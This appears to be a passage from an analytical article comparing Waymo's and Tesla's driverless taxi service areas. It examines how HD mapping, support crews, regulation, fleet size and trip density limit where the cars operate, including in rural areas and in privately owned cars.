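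At the street density assumed above, 250 square miles would contain about 6,600 miles of street. Waymo must have mapped and tested most of those streets well before that week. Three of the five places are in California, where the utilities commission had approved the larger territory about ten weeks earlier. That approval may therefore have determined when much of the new area opened.

Waymo has not published the total size of its service area. The next table gives the available figures in square miles, with Tesla's for comparison. Some come from outside trackers, who measure the boundaries the companies draw.

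| City | Waymo | Tesla, driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 350 | No service |
| Nashville | About 80 | No service |
| San Antonio | 59 | 274 |
| Denver | About 50 at launch | No service |
| Houston | 49 | 254 |
| Las Vegas | 24 | No service |
| Dallas | No figure | 31 |

The Nashville figure comes from Williams, *Waymo service expands to Green Hills, among other areas*. The figures omit Los Angeles and the Bay Area, which are both probably large. Even if Waymo's 15 areas averaged 150 square miles, they would cover less than 0.1% of US land, although a much larger share of the population lives there.

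### Tesla has boundaries too

Tesla's driverless taxis do without an HD map but still don't serve a whole state, which suggests that the need for a map isn't the main reason driverless services cover such small areas. In November, Tesla's taxis served parts of eight cities, all in Texas and Florida (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). The Miami service had started in July with only a small section of the city (Chen, 2026, *Tesla expands robotaxi service to small section of Miami*).

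Tesla began driverless rides in Houston in April 2026 in an area of about 25 square miles and didn't enlarge it until late October, when it grew to 254 square miles, according to IT之家's *造型像火箭！特斯拉休斯顿Robotaxi服务范围扩至10倍，面积是Waymo的5倍* (2026). Something other than a missing HD map kept the cars within the original area for those six months.

Validation, a shortage of cars or the need for support staff may have set Tesla's service boundaries. Waymo has crews in every city who drive away cars that can't continue, and any driverless service needs something similar. If a crew has to reach any car within half an hour at an average of 25 mph, and the trip by road is 1.3 times the straight-line distance, the car can be up to 9.6 miles away in a straight line. One base could then cover about 290 square miles, slightly more than Tesla's San Antonio area. The need for support staff alone could therefore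 explain boundaries of this size, whatever map the cars carried.

Regulation is a clearer limit in the Bay Area, where California's rules mean Tesla's taxis still have supervising drivers. Airports also have their own requirements. Waymo would have to get a permit and register as a commercial operator to serve Denver's airport. Tesla's expanded service area in Houston excludes both of the city's main airports.

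Tesla's boundaries show that removing the HD map doesn't remove the other limits. Mapping may still slow Waymo's expansion, since Waymo could face all the same limits and have to map the streets as well. Tesla's recent expansions are consistent with that. Its San Antonio service opened in November with more than four times the area of Waymo's, which had been carrying passengers there since February. Tesla's taxis may also carry more map data than its customers' cars do, which would make the comparison less reliable.

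The size of a service area is also a poor guide to the level of service within it. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that Tesla had only 34 cars for the enlarged Houston area, or one for every 7.5 square miles. Waymo had a couple of dozen cars in Denver, or one for about every two square miles. In *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio*, Schock (2026) relays a warning from Electrek that earlier measurements in Texas often found only part of Tesla's advertised area open for booking.

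A boundary also excludes a larger share of trips than of residents, because both ends of a trip have to be inside it. Tesla's San Antonio area contains about 51% of the metropolitan population. If people travelled between randomly chosen homes, 26% of trips (0.51²) would start and finish there. Real trips tend to be shorter than that, so the share is probably higher, but a company still gains a lot from connecting neighbouring districts.

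### Freeways, car parks and new countries

Waymo's cars have stayed off freeways since November because they failed to handle closed lanes. Freeways are among the best-mapped roads, and a more precise map would not have fixed the problem. Even before the pause, Waymo planned to test driverless cars on Dallas freeways only after opening its service on ordinary streets.

A survey car may need permission to enter private roads and car parks. Many car parks also have faded markings and rules that only the owner knows. But a car moving at 15 km/h can stop gently in about 4 metres, so it has much less need for a map of what lies beyond its sensors' range. A driverless taxi can avoid these places by picking people up at the kerb. A privately owned car has to get into its owner's driveway, but it could learn the driveway from a few trips with the owner at the wheel.

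A new country takes more work. Dolgov said Waymo couldn't simply use its San Francisco system in London. Driving on the left is fairly easy for software, he said, but the company still has to collect local data, adapt the system and validate it. Waymo announced its Toronto service in October 2026 and plans to carry the first riders in 2028, which would make the wait between announcement and first rides at least twice as long as in Dallas. The map is only part of the reason, since Waymo also has to build local facilities and cope with snow. Dolgov named winter weather as one of the hardest things to carry over from other cities, because it requires heated, self-cleaning sensors and good control on slippery roads.

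China is the clearest case of the need for HD maps keeping companies out of a market, because its surveying law stops foreign companies from making their own. But a foreign company whose cars didn't use HD maps would still need a licensed partner to collect its training data.

### Rural roads

Collison asked Dolgov whether Waymo would ever serve every US postal address, including those in Ketchikan, a small town in Alaska. Dolgov had no doubt that it would. He said this was "not a technical problem" and that remote places have too few trips to justify keeping taxis on standby.

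The arithmetic supports him on taxis. If idle cars are scattered at random, with n of them per square mile, the average straight-line distance from a customer to the nearest one is

1 / (2√n)

miles. For an average wait of ten minutes at 45 mph, with roads 1.3 times as long as the straight line, a rural county of 1,000 square miles needs about eight idle cars. If its residents take 40 taxi rides a day, each car gets five. By Dolgov's figures, Waymo's 3,000 cars were giving about half a million rides a week in March, or 24 per car per day. A company with a limited number of cars would put them in the city.

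The opposing view is that the map itself is a technical obstacle, and that a car that infers lanes from its sensors could use a country road nobody has surveyed. Tesla's strategy for customers' cars relies on this idea. Its taxis don't test the idea, because they also stay in cities. Supervised driving on rural roads doesn't settle the question either, because the human driver may be providing information that the map would have provided.

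Trip density and mapping are also harder to separate than Dolgov suggests. Taxis update the map only where they drive, so a country road with too few passengers to make a taxi profitable also tends to have a less reliable map. Dolgov could still be right if Waymo's cars can drive safely with an old map, perhaps by slowing down where they can't confirm it. He didn't discuss this in the interview, and launches in city centres provide little evidence about it.

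### Cars that people own

Dolgov suggested that a privately owned car with Waymo's system might suit remote places better than a taxi. A taxi company would not have to pay for an idle car, because the owner would already have bought it. But the map problem would be harder, because an owner expects to go anywhere, whereas a taxi company can refuse trips that leave its area.

If someone makes three trips a day and the car can handle 95% of them by itself, it would fail on about 55 trips a year. That is a small nuisance for an owner who can drive and whose car has a steering wheel, because the owner can take over before the car leaves the mapped roads. Someone who can't drive couldn't make those trips in the car, and neither could the owner of a car without a steering wheel, like Tesla's Cybercab. Incomplete map coverage matters most for these people, who are also among those with the most to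 gain from a driverless car.

Dolgov would not say when people might be able to buy a car with Waymo's system. Tesla says unsupervised driving in owners' cars will start in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest, IT之家 reports. If Tesla lets those cars drive without supervision on any road, they will be a much better test of driving without an HD map than its taxis have been. If it limits them to certain areas, its stated reasons for the limits will matter more than the size of the areas.
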